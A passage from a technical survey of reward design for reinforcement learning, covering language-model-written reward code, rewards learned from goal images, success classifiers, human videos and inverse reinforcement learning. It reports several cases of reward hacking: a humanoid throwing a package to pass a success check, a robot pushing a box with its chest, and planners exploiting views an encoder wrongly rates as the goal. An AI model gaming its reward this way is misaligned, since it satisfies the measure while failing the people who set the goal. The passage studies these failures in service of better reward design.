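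In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind Eureka, used a foundation model for most of the evaluation of trained agents. They stated their goal in one sentence: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions per round from this and a commented list of the game's variables, and a filter chose five for training. GPT-4.1 then compared the five resulting agents in pairs, using video and numerical data from the game, and a Bradley-Terry model converted these comparisons into a ranking. One of the researchers wrote comments on the top-ranked agent. After four rounds, the team trained a new agent on the final reward function for five times as long as the earlier agents.

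They compared these agents with GT Sophy, a racing agent whose reward Sony's experts and game designers had refined over time. Each agent started last in a field of 20 cars. Any agent that spent more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy training runs counted as finishing last. They ran ten searches with each version of their system.

| | Full system | One reward per round, as in Text2Reward | No human comments |
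|---|---|---|---|
| Agents within the collision and track limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Better average finish than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best agent's average distance to the first car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

GT Sophy's average distance was 318 metres, and a human expert with over 25 years of experience in the series averaged 549. The 243 metres came from the best of ten searches, so a user should not expect it from one attempt. Still, the system produced an agent within GT Sophy's limits every time from a vague sentence and four rounds of comments, even though the limits were biased in GT Sophy's favour.

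The version without human comments is closer to full automation, but it did much worse. Its judge, GPT-4.1, was reasonably good at choosing the better of two agents, which is apparently easier than explaining what the winner still does wrong. It agreed with people familiar with the game on 74% of pairs, while people agreed with each other on 79%. With video alone, its agreement fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

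Ma and colleagues also tried two new goals, driving the whole race in reverse and drifting as much as possible. For each goal, they changed the sentence describing it and ran one search. After watching the agents, they judged that the agents had learned each behaviour, but they did not measure how well the agents performed it. This is the clearest example here of changing a goal with little effort, although each search still trained a new set of agents.

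### Comparing generated code with expert code

The rewards that language models wrote for Gran Turismo mostly contain the same components as the expert-written one. Ma and colleagues sorted 200 of them by component. All 200 rewarded progress and penalised collisions and leaving the track, about 91% penalised jerky driving, and 59% rewarded clean overtaking.

The weights differed more. By adjusting only the weights, the researchers could make nearly all the generated rewards correlate almost perfectly with the best one. They then retrained agents on two poor rewards with adjusted weights. One agent improved. The other gained places but collided more often than the agent trained on the best reward, so a nearly perfect correlation did not guarantee the same driving.

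Similarity to an expert's reward is also a poor guide to quality. In Gran Turismo, the correlation between a reward's similarity to GT Sophy's reward and the finishing place of the agent trained on it was only −0.18. Ma and colleagues found that most of Eureka's rewards were only weakly correlated with the expert rewards they outperformed, and a few were negatively correlated. The search can find rewards that people would not have thought of, but asking whether an expert would have written a reward is an unreliable way to check it.

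### Results with newer models

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-5. On 12 tabletop tasks, Eureka's loop reached a success rate of 87%, compared with 74% for the benchmark's hand-written dense rewards. The paper's own system, RDA, reached 90%. RDA splits the instruction into subtasks and uses GPT-5 to identify which ones went wrong from videos of the trained agents.

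The difference between the two systems was larger on four tasks for a simulated humanoid. In one, the robot had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package. This counted as a success because the benchmark only tested whether the package arrived.

RDA also had a problem at first, as its robot leaned on the box and pushed with its torso. GPT-5 noted the weak hand contact, and the revised code multiplied the reward for forward motion by a contact term that requires both hands:

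```
push = forward_motion * min(left_contact, right_contact)
```

A robot that pushes the box with its chest now earns no reward for moving it. On this task, RDA's score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the search, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the hand-written reward. Across the four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, though Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. GPT-4.1 assigned the instruction scores, so they measure agreement between two OpenAI models more directly than agreement with people.

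*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods under matched conditions, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Most of them performed about equally well. The paper also tested 30 design choices, of which only four clearly helped. Further rounds of revision brought diminishing returns, probably because later revisions mostly adjust weights. Feedback clearly mattered in three of the ten tasks. In one of these, opening a drawer, 16 candidates in a single round did worse than 16 spread over several rounds.

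Language models no longer seem to struggle to write plausible reward functions. In one set of experiments, all of the roughly 600 candidates gave a scripted expert more reward than an agent acting at random. Plausible rewards can still have very different effects. On a button-pressing task, eight candidates all passed the initial code checks, but the agent trained with the best one succeeded 89% of the time, while the agent trained with the worst never succeeded.

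Policies could score well without moving naturally. Of 67 trained policies for humanoid walking and crawling, nine earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers expect stronger language models to widen this gap between reward and naturalness unless natural movement becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

### What a new goal still needs

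Generated code can use only the variables it is given, so it doesn't remove the work of measuring them. Even in Gran Turismo, where the game stores them all, the researchers had to make sure that the variables had clear names and comments.

The loop also needs a judge, whose mistakes affect every later round. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, Claude Opus 5 rated poor agents from video about as accurately as people did, but its average error almost doubled for high-scoring agents, to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was uncertain, but if real, it would make the judge least useful near the end of a search. Some camera views also hid the outcome the model was supposed to rate, which the researchers noticed only when people looked at the clips.

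Then there is the training. The systems differ in who judges the candidates, but all of them train many agents for each new goal:

| System | Judge | Agents trained to find one reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | The benchmark's success measure | Up to 400 |
| Gran Turismo | GPT-4.1, with a person's comments on the winner | 20 |
| RDA | GPT-5 | 20 for tabletop tasks, 40 for humanoids |

A full GT Sophy training run takes about ten days on one A100 processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The search uses runs a fifth as long, so 20 of them take about 40 processor-days, and training the final agent takes another ten. The Gran Turismo filter was meant to reject bad rewards before training, but it needed around 100 comparisons to predict results reliably, and a search collected at most 40.

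Language model calls are cheap compared with simulation runs. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that Eurekaverse, a related system that writes training environments, needed about 15 dollars of language model use and 24 hours on eight graphics processors. They conclude that reliable evidence about what programs do in the physical world remains expensive, even as the programs become cheap to write. Newer agents can take over more of the work around the reward. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes one that uses failed simulation runs to decide whether to revise the reward or collect more demonstrations, which saves a person's time but still requires the runs.

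Researchers routinely test a finished reward by training new agents on it. Ma and colleagues trained five to measure the performance of Eureka's final reward, which is fixed code. This is the demanding retraining test that McKinney and colleagues proposed for learned rewards, but the new agents used the same learning algorithm as the search. A reward selected with one algorithm may work badly with another, as the experts' rewards in the Hungry Thirsty study did.

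A policy that succeeds in simulation may still fail on a real robot. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, DrEureka, a successor to Eureka, prompts the language model to write rewards for smooth, stable motion and varies the simulator's physics during training. Its developers then judge the resulting policies by comparing them on the real robot.

People can read and edit generated reward code, which is also the main advantage of hand-written rewards over learned networks. If the robot pushes a box with its chest, an engineer can find the term that rewards forward motion and make it depend on hand contact. But the engineer has to know about the problem first. A reward for moving a package to a target looks reasonable in code, and someone has to watch the robot to find out that it throws the package.

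## Rewards learned from goal images and examples of success

If a photograph of the open drawer defines the robot arm's goal, changing the goal takes only another photograph. But the quality of the reward depends on how well the program measures the match between the camera's view and the photograph.

### Comparing pictures with a fixed formula

Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi (2016), in *Perceptual Reward Functions*, used a measure of similarity that involves no learning. Their reward is

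R = exp(−D)

where D is the distance between the agent's view and the goal picture. Identical pictures earn 1, a distance of 1 earns 0.37, and a distance of 3 earns 0.05.

Edwards and colleagues compared the pictures using histograms of oriented gradients, a standard way to describe shapes. Comparing them pixel by pixel would have made D depend heavily on colour and lighting. The program divides each picture into cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell. The resulting list of numbers describes edges and leaves out colour. D is the straight-line distance between the two pictures' lists.

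This method of rewarding an agent for matching a goal picture was tested on two video games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The goal picture was a plain black screen, since bricks disappear when they break. The agent reached a nearly optimal score, higher than that of an agent that earned 1 point per brick. In Flappy Bird, the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. The goal picture showed the bird in a gap, and the program compared it with the best-matching part of the screen. This agent also did better than one with a hand-written reward.

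These results are weaker evidence than they look. In Breakout, the agent with the hand-written reward did well at first and then got worse, and Edwards and colleagues suspect that its learning rate needed tuning. The learned reward, exp(−D), is always positive, so the agents earned something for every step they stayed alive, whatever was on the screen. Staying alive is most of the skill in both games, so an agent that earned a constant 1 per step would probably also have learned to return the ball and avoid the pipes. Edwards and colleagues noticed this problem and looked at the screens that earned the most and the least, which seemed right, but a comparison with a constant reward would have been a better test.

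Their third experiment doesn't have this problem. An agent had ten steps to make a simulated robot face look happy or surprised by moving its eyebrows and mouth. The goal was a movement, so the program condensed each sequence of frames into one picture, with recent motion brighter than older motion. The agent learned the correct expressions when the goal picture came from the simulator, as it did with a hand-written reward. It still learned to stretch the robot's mouth for happiness and raise its eyebrows for surprise when the goal pictures came from videos of people, although training on the happy face had not settled after 10,000 attempts.

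A new goal of the same kind needs only a new picture. However, the researchers chose different cell sizes for the three tasks, so some tuning remained. The formula also treats all edges alike. If someone leaves a mug next to the cabinet, the mug's edges lower the reward just as the edges of a closed drawer do. In *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016) object to goal pictures in general because a single picture does not show which parts matter, so a shadow on a door could count for more than whether the door is open.

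### Learning which pictures match

In their 2017 paper on cross-domain rewards, Edwards and colleagues replaced the fixed formula with a learned one, so the goal picture could look completely different from anything the agent sees. They used photographs of hand signs, sheet music, and spectrograms, which show how strong each frequency in a sound is at each moment.

Their system has two neural networks, called encoders, which have the same layout but learn separate weights. One turns the agent's view into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for the goal picture. The reward is the dot product of the two lists, calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results.

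Take a maze with a green and a blue room, where the goal picture is a hand sign for G or B. The encoders for the maze produced lists of 100 numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose they currently give these results:

| | Sign for G: (1, 1) | Sign for B: (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| View from the green room: (2, 1) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| View from the blue room: (0.5, 2) | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The training data consist of matching pairs, each with a view of a reached goal and the goal picture that belongs to it. At each training step, the program draws two pairs and calculates a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

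loss = max(0, first mismatch − match + 1) + max(0, second mismatch − match + 1)

For the green pair, the match is the green room with the sign for G, at 3.0. One mismatch combines the same sign with the wrong room, at 2.5, and the other combines the same room with the wrong sign, at 1.0. Then

loss = max(0, 2.5 − 3.0 + 1) + max(0, 1.0 − 3.0 + 1) = 0.5 + 0 = 0.5

The first term is positive because the match's score of 3.0 is only 0.5 higher than the mismatch's 2.5, so training adjusts the encoders to raise the 3.0, lower the 2.5, or both. The second term is zero because the match is already ahead by more than 1. This loss, called a hinge loss, stops changing the encoders once the match scores at least 1 higher than each mismatch.

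This loss depends only on differences between rewards, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Every view in the pairs shows a reached goal. Training never includes a view from a hallway, so the loss does not constrain the reward there.

#### New goals and new mazes

Edwards and colleagues tested the encoders on two tasks. In the maze with coloured rooms, the goal picture is either a hand sign for the first letter of the target room's colour or a spectrogram of a spoken command such as "Go to the blue room". In the music task, the agent plays four bars on a piano and observes a spectrogram of what it has played. The goal picture is either a spectrogram of the desired song played on a guitar or the song's sheet music.

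The first test measured how often a view of a reached goal earned its highest reward with the correct goal picture, using 5,000 randomly chosen pairs not in the training data.

| Goal picture | Correct | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hand sign | 98.0% | 34.2% |
| Spoken command | 98.6% | 34.2% |
| Guitar recording | 90.4% | 0.2% |
| Sheet music | 88.8% | 0.2% |

The scores for music are lower but more impressive. Seven notes in two lengths allow roughly ten million four-bar songs, so nearly all the songs in the test must have been new. The mazes have only three room colours, so a new pair there combines a new maze with a colour the encoders were trained on. The reward generalised to new goals, as long as they came in a familiar form.

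The researchers then trained agents in two new mazes. The spoken command worked in both, but the hand sign worked in only one, although the two had almost the same retrieval accuracy. A map of the rewards showed that the hand sign also gave some reward in the hallways, though less than in the correct room, which probably explains the failure.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 2 per step at a spot in the hallway and 3 per step in the correct room. Over the 1,000 steps of an attempt, it collects 2,000 if it stays in the hallway and at least 2,940 if it walks 20 steps to the room and stays there. Going to the room is still the best policy, but the agent has to discover this. If the cells along the way give less than 2, its first steps toward the room lower its reward, and it can easily get stuck in the hallway. The retrieval test could not detect this problem because it contained only reached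 goals. Edwards and colleagues concluded that retrieval accuracy should not be the only measure of a reward.

With this method, changing the goal takes one new picture, but each new type of picture needs a new model. Encoders trained on hand signs do not work on speech, so someone would have to collect new pairs and train again. In these experiments, a program generated the pairs, and the researchers did not examine how many were needed. For the drawer, a person might have to pair hundreds of camera views with sketches before a new sketch could serve as a goal.

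### Success classifiers and false positives

Edwards and colleagues proposed adding random states to the training data to prevent rewards in hallways. A success classifier uses this idea directly by learning from examples of both success and failure. It estimates the probability p that the current view shows a finished task. The reward is usually log p, which is −0.01 when p is 99%, −0.69 when p is 50% and −4.6 when p is 1%.

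The owner can supply pictures of success, but someone also has to decide which pictures of failure to include. A simple choice is to let the arm move at random and label every camera image as a failure. But a trained arm gets into situations that one moving at random doesn't. It might hold its gripper in front of the camera, and the classifier might misclassify this view as an open drawer.

Such false positives are much more harmful in a reward than in most uses of a classifier. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts 1% of the views that an arm encounters when moving at random. Over 25,000 steps, the arm would pass through about 250 of them. An arm that is learning would keep returning to them, because they give the same reward as real successes. If the classifier instead rejects some real successes, the arm can still get rewarded for the others.

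Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, addressed this with a method called VICE, which keeps collecting failures as the policy changes:

1. The policy makes some attempts.
2. The classifier learns to separate the supplied successes from what the policy just did.
3. The policy trains on the updated reward, and the loop starts again.

If the arm discovers that covering the camera pays well, those views become examples of failure in the next round, and their reward falls.

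This creates a new problem once the arm really opens the drawer, because its successes then also count as failures. VICE deals with this by building the policy's own behaviour into the classifier's output:

D = p / (p + π)

Here p is the learned score for success, and π is the probability that the policy assigns to the action it took. Suppose p is 0.8. When the policy rarely takes the action (π = 0.2), D is 0.8. Once the policy has learned to take it most of the time (π = 0.8), D falls to 0.5, and the classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's behaviour from the examples. The action is still worth taking, because p is still 0.8.

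In simulation, Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a plain classifier whose failure examples came from random movement, and with the true sparse reward. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs, so lower is better.

| Task | Success examples | Plain classifier | VICE | True sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving through a maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
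| Four-legged robot walking to a spot | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushing an object | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The four-legged robot started 3 metres from its goal and made little progress with the plain classifier because of that distance. VICE beat the true sparse reward on the two harder tasks, probably because its scores rise gradually as the robot approaches the goal. On the pushing task, it did about as well as a hand-written dense reward, which requires the object's position. However, VICE used 10,000 examples of success, which are easy to collect only in a simulator.

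#### Fewer pictures and some questions

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, reduced the number of photographs needed to 80 per task on a real robot. The robot also asked a person 25 to 75 times during training whether a particular view showed success.

Singh and colleagues chose the view with the highest predicted chance of success since the last question and asked a person whether it showed success. If the person says no, the robot has found a false positive, probably one that the policy was about to exploit. Asking about the examples the classifier is least sure of, a common approach in machine learning, worked poorly.

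They compared four versions on three tasks. The percentages are success rates over ten attempts.

| | Push a mug onto a coaster | Drape a cloth over a box | Put a book on a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot time | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Questions | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| VICE with questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Questions only | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE only | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Plain classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

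Ten attempts are too few to conclude much from the difference between 60% and 100%, but the plain classifier's failure on every task is unlikely to be due to chance.

The bookshelf task also shows an advantage of classifiers over goal pictures. A book in any of the shelf's empty slots counted as success. Singh and colleagues included photographs of books in different slots, and the robot usually chose the nearest slot. With a single goal picture, it would have aimed for the same slot every time.

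For the upper drawer, the owner would need 80 more photographs and have to answer another round of questions. Singh and colleagues also measured the policies that had trained alongside the classifiers, so they did not test retraining.

### Rewards from videos of people

A video shows the steps towards a goal as well as the result. Sermanet and colleagues built rewards from about a dozen phone videos per task. Their program splits each video into steps so that the frames within a step have similar features in an existing image-recognition network. It then trains a small classifier for each step after the first. The reward is the sum of the classifiers' outputs, with each step counting twice as much as the one before, so it rises with progress and is highest when the task is finished.

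A real robot arm learned to open a door from a reward based on videos, even when all of them showed people using their own hands. It learned about as fast as an arm whose reward came from a motion sensor in the door handle. The video-based reward also still rose when a door of a different colour opened.

The classifiers were not very precise. On test videos of door opening, the steps they recognised overlapped with the steps a person had marked by 75% when the program used two steps and by 54% when it used three. This was enough for the arm to learn to open the door, but it started from a hand-guided movement that already worked about 10% of the time, so the reward only had to improve a movement that was nearly right. A fixed camera also helped. In a test video of the other task, pouring, the reward did not rise while liquid filled the glass, perhaps because both were transparent.

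Each new task needed its own videos and classifiers. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, reduced this to a single video of a person, with no further training of the reward. Their network takes two videos and estimates the probability that they show the same task. They trained it on a modest number of robot recordings and a large collection of crowd-sourced clips of people doing things like closing or pushing an object. To specify a new task, a person performs it once on video. The robot's reward is the estimated probability that its own video shows the same task.

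For the test on a real robot, Chen and colleagues used robot recordings made in front of a file cabinet, then replaced the cabinet with a toy kitchen. The robot had to close the kitchen's door, a familiar task in a new place, and push a tissue box to the left, a new task.

| Training data | Close the door | Push the box left |
|---|---|---|
| Robot recordings only | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| With human videos of 2 tasks | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
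| With human videos of 6 tasks | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| With human videos of 9 tasks | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| With human videos of 12 tasks | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| No reward, random actions | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The human videos clearly helped, including videos of unrelated tasks. It is much less clear that videos of six tasks are better than videos of nine or twelve, because there were only 20 attempts each. In simulation, with 300 attempts per task, videos of nine tasks did best on new tasks, averaging a 55% success rate compared with 33% for robot recordings alone.

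Pushing the box to the left was only partly new. It is the mirror image of a task in the robot recordings, and the part of the network that encodes videos had trained on the whole collection of human clips, with all 174 of its actions, before Chen and colleagues held any tasks back. Only the part that compares two encoded videos had not been trained on the new task.

The robot used this reward to plan its actions rather than to learn a policy. A separate model predicted what the camera would see after many possible sequences of actions, and the robot carried out the sequence whose predicted video scored highest. A planner that scores a limited number of predicted videos has fewer chances to encounter a false positive than a policy that trains for thousands of attempts, so a reward that works for planning may still fail in reinforcement learning.

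### Distances that measure progress

Later work returned to goal images, but with a measure of distance learned from a large amount of video. The best-known example is VIP, introduced in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022). It learned from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of everyday activities.

If a video clip ends with an open drawer, its last frame can serve as a goal picture, and the earlier frames show the scene one second before the goal, two seconds before, and so on. VIP trains an encoder so that the distance between a frame and the goal picture reflects how many steps are left. Every section of every video provides such an example, so the videos need no labels. Training also requires no record of which muscles or motors produced the movement, so videos of people can be used for robots.

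The robot's reward is how much the learned distance to the goal shrinks, so moving back and forth earns no net reward, as with potential-based shaping. But shaping is added to a true reward, whereas here the learned distance is the only source of reward. If the encoder represents a gripper in front of the drawer as close to the goal, the best policy under this reward is to put the gripper there.

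Ma and colleagues tested VIP on 12 simulated kitchen tasks, each from three camera positions and with one goal picture per task and camera. A planner using VIP's reward solved about 30% of them, and 44% when it could try more action sequences. In the same test with other image encoders, trained on photographs or with other methods on video, trying more sequences often led to worse results, because the planner found more views that the encoder wrongly placed near the goal. This is reward hacking by a planner, and it suggests that researchers should test an image reward with a strong optimiser before relying on it.

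VIP's reward could also be used to train new policies by trial and error, and these succeeded 40% of the time. Policies trained with the true sparse reward never succeeded. For eight of the 12 tasks, there was at least one camera position from which VIP's reward agreed closely with a hand-written dense reward. The camera's position can therefore matter a lot, and a user might have to try several.

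The researchers used VIP differently on a real arm. They recorded about 20 demonstrations per task and trained a policy to copy them, giving more weight to the moments that VIP rated as progress. This policy closed a drawer in all ten attempts, while a policy that copied every moment equally closed it in five. For folding a towel, the success rates were 90% and 20%. Recording demonstrations takes the user much more work than supplying a picture, but it avoids hours of trial and error on the robot.

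Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, extended the method to goals described in words. They trained on 90,000 kitchen clips with short descriptions and added a second objective that each description should match the last frame of its own clip better than the last frames of other clips. Edwards and colleagues took a similar approach in 2017, using hand signs instead of sentences. LIV also learns from the earlier frames, so its reward can rise before the task is finished.

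With LIV, the user of a robot arm can type "open the middle drawer" and get a dense reward. LIV was trained on kitchen clips that showed only people, but in many cases it also gave sensible rewards for videos of robots. Where it didn't, the user could continue the same training on a small set of recordings from their own robot. Ma and colleagues expected some of this adaptation to be necessary because words can mean different things in different kitchens.

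### Reusing a reward on new objects

Most of these methods try to make a new goal easy to state. Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, instead kept the goal the same and tested whether they could use one learned reward to retrain robots to handle many objects that were not in the reward's training data.

A reward trained to distinguish a policy's attempts from demonstrations is poorly suited to training a new policy. Once the original policy's attempts are as good as the demonstrations, the classifier can no longer tell them apart and may give both the same score, so a new policy starting from scratch would learn little from it. DrS therefore trains its classifiers to separate successful attempts from failed ones, a difference that remains however good the policy becomes.

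It also divides the task into stages. For the drawer, stage 0 could be approaching the handle, stage 1 holding it, and stage 2 having the drawer open. A person writes a yes-or-no test for each change of stage, and a separate classifier learns to recognise progress within each stage. The reward in stage k is

R = k + ⅓ tanh(fₖ)

where fₖ is that classifier's output and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. In stage 0 the reward lies between −0.33 and 0.33, and in stage 1 between 0.67 and 1.33. Every state in a later stage thus pays more than any state in an earlier one, even if the classifiers make mistakes.

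Mu and colleagues tested this in simulation on three kinds of task:

| Task | Objects used to learn the reward | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and move it to a target | 74 | 1,600 |
| Turn on a faucet | 10 | 50 |
| Open a cabinet door | 4 | 6 |

On the new objects, the learned reward trained policies about as well as the benchmark's hand-written dense reward in the object-moving and faucet tasks. On cabinet doors, it did better than the other learned rewards and a simple reward for reaching each stage, but Mu and colleagues don't claim that it matched the hand-written one. About 97% of the more than 1,000 new variants are different objects for the arm to pick up, so the test is less broad than the total suggests.

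DrS takes much less human work than writing a reward by hand. The hand-written reward for cabinet doors has more than 100 lines of code and ten candidate terms, while DrS needs only two tests beyond the final success condition: whether the robot has grasped the handle, and whether the door is open far enough. The details of the tests also seem to matter less than the weights in a hand-written reward. In the picking task, one test checks whether the object is within 2.5 centimetres of its target, and changing this to 5 or 10 centimetres made little difference to training. DrS does need more than one stage, since a version with only one failed.

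Mu and colleagues also tried the combination of VICE and questions that had worked every time on Singh and colleagues' real robot. They let it check the true success condition without limit, but it never succeeded, even on the objects used to learn the reward. Mu and colleagues suspect that a success classifier gives too little guidance early on, when nearly everything the robot does is far from success and earns a similarly low reward. This would fit the earlier results, because in two of Singh and colleagues' three tasks the robot started with the cloth or the book already in its gripper.

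DrS still needs new stage tests and a newly learned reward when the goal changes, because its reward for opening doors is no use for putting a mug in a drawer. The tests are easy to write in a simulator, but on a real robot they would need touch sensors, a tracking system or a model that can judge camera images. Mu and colleagues suggest using vision-language models to judge the images, and report that ChatGPT proposed stages much like their own.

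General vision-language models, and dedicated reward models trained on recordings from many different robots, now do much of what these specialised encoders and classifiers did.

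## Rewards inferred from demonstrations, and whether they survive a new environment

A demonstration can show details that a photograph of the open drawer leaves out, such as whether someone pulled gently or kept the arm away from a glass. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that the demonstrator could have been maximising. The robot can then train on this reward in a new setting, such as a cabinet with stiffer runners. Behavioural cloning, a simpler alternative, trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions.

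*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a car that learns from drivers' demonstrations on a closed test track but will later drive on city streets. The car must infer the drivers' goals from their behaviour, which usually has more than one explanation.

### From behaviour to a reward

The search goes roughly like this:

1. Someone demonstrates the task several times.
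2. The program starts with an arbitrary reward function and trains a policy on it.
3. It compares the policy with the demonstrations. It raises the reward for whatever the demonstrator does more often than the policy, and lowers the reward for whatever the policy does more often.
4. It trains the policy on the changed reward and compares again, until the two behave alike.
5. In the new environment, it trains a new policy on the finished reward.

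The comparison needs an assumption about how the demonstrator's behaviour depends on the reward. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator always acts optimally. But then a reward of zero everywhere would explain any demonstration, because every behaviour is optimal under that reward, and a single mistake by the demonstrator would rule out the true reward.

Many methods therefore use the maximum-entropy model, in which the demonstrator maximises

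expected sum of γᵗ(rₜ + αHₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, Hₜ is the entropy of the demonstrator's choice (a measure of how random it is), and the weight α sets how much that randomness counts. Such a demonstrator usually takes the better action, but not always. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate motivate the model with a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. A traveller who sometimes makes mistakes may sensibly choose the direct train.

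If α is 1 and the environment itself involves no chance, the probability of a whole attempt τ is

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the attempt's return and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible attempts. With only two possible attempts, this is the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons. The program looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. If demonstrators take one of two routes eight times out of ten, the best-fitting reward gives that route a return 1.39 higher, because exp(1.39) is 4. A reward of zero everywhere predicts five out of ten, so it no longer fits.

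### Two explanations for pressing left

Suppose an agent starts in a hallway with two buttons. Pressing left takes it to a green room, and pressing right takes it to a blue one. It spends one step in the room and the attempt ends. The demonstrator mostly presses left. Two rewards could explain this:

- the room reward pays 1 for being in the green room
- the button reward pays 0.9 for pressing left

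The room reward arrives one step later, so with γ = 0.9 it is also worth 0.9 at the start. The two rewards are therefore worth the same on every attempt until someone swaps the rooms.

| Layout and action | Return under the room reward | Return under the button reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original, press left | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Original, press right | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped, press left | 0 | 0.9 |
| Swapped, press right | 0.9 | 0 |

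In the original layout, both rewards predict that the demonstrator presses left 71% of the time, so no number of extra demonstrations there would help to choose between them. If the demonstrator wanted to reach the green room, a robot trained on the button reward in the swapped layout would reliably go to the wrong place.

Demonstrations in the swapped layout do help distinguish the two rewards. Under the room reward, the demonstrator should now press the right-hand button 71% of the time, compared with 29% under the button reward. Each press of the right-hand button multiplies the odds of the room reward over the button reward by 2.46, and five in a row multiply them by 90.

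The exact match in the original layout is a case of potential-based shaping. With a potential of 1 in the green room and 0 elsewhere, shaping turns the room reward into the button reward. This shaping preserves the best policy only while pressing left leads to the same place.

### What one environment leaves open

This ambiguity does no harm if the robot stays in the environment where the demonstrations were given. Skalse and Abate prove that all rewards that fit a maximum-entropy demonstrator's policy rank every possible policy in that environment in the same order. The proof assumes unlimited data and a demonstrator who follows the maximum-entropy model exactly.

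Skalse and Abate's results for new environments are much worse. Their theorem covers any method that assumes the demonstrator cares only about the average reward of each action, not how that reward varies across the action's possible outcomes. The three most common models of demonstrators all assume this. If the new dynamics differ from the old ones in even one state, the demonstrations are always compatible with two rewards whose distance in the new environment is 1, the maximum on a scale based on how the rewards rank policies.

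Their example is a grid with a slippery floor. An agent that presses "right" moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other three directions work the same way. The following numbers fit their description:

| Move | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 3 | −3 |
| Diagonally right | 0 | 3 |
| Straight left | −3 | 3 |
| Diagonally left | 0 | −3 |
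| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, pressing right gives an average reward of (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1 under reward A and (−3 + 3 + 3)/3 = 1 under reward B. Pressing left gives −1 under both, and pressing up or down gives 0, so a demonstrator would behave identically under the two rewards. On a dry floor the agent always moves straight, so going right gives 3 under A and −3 under B.

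Reward B is an odd goal, and a method that prefers simple rewards would probably choose A. Skalse and Abate discuss how the guarantees can be better than in the worst case if the true reward is likely to be simple and the program looks for a simple one. But this preference would not help the program choose between the room reward and the button reward in the hallway example, because they are about equally simple.

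The same problem arises when the robot uses a different discount factor from the demonstrator. Suppose a hidden term in the learned reward adds 900 points for entering a side corridor and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At γ = 0.9 these cancel, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. At γ = 0.89 the detour gains 10 points, and at γ = 0.91 it loses 10. If the actual goal is worth 1 point, the hidden term outweighs it and determines what the robot does.

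Rewards are harder to infer from human demonstrations because people do not follow any of the standard models of behaviour. For example, most methods assume a constant discount factor, but behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, at a rate that falls as the delay grows. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Methods based on the maximum-entropy model and its relatives are robust to some other errors, but methods that assume perfect optimality are not robust to any.

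### Rewards that depend only on the state

One way to rule out the button reward is to forbid rewards for actions. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method called AIRL around this idea. Like VICE, it trains a classifier to separate the supplied examples, here demonstrations, from the policy's own attempts. The classifier's output again has the form p / (p + π), where π is the probability of the policy's action. In AIRL, p is exp(f), with

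f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The function g is the reward and depends only on the current state. The other two terms have the form of potential-based shaping. They let the classifier represent what it learns about which actions work in the training environment separately from g. After training, the researchers discard h and keep g.

Fu and colleagues prove that a learned reward is correct for all dynamics, not just those of the training environment, under three conditions:

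- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The learned reward also depends only on the state, and it leads to the optimal policy in the training environment.
- The training dynamics link all the states. Two states count as linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

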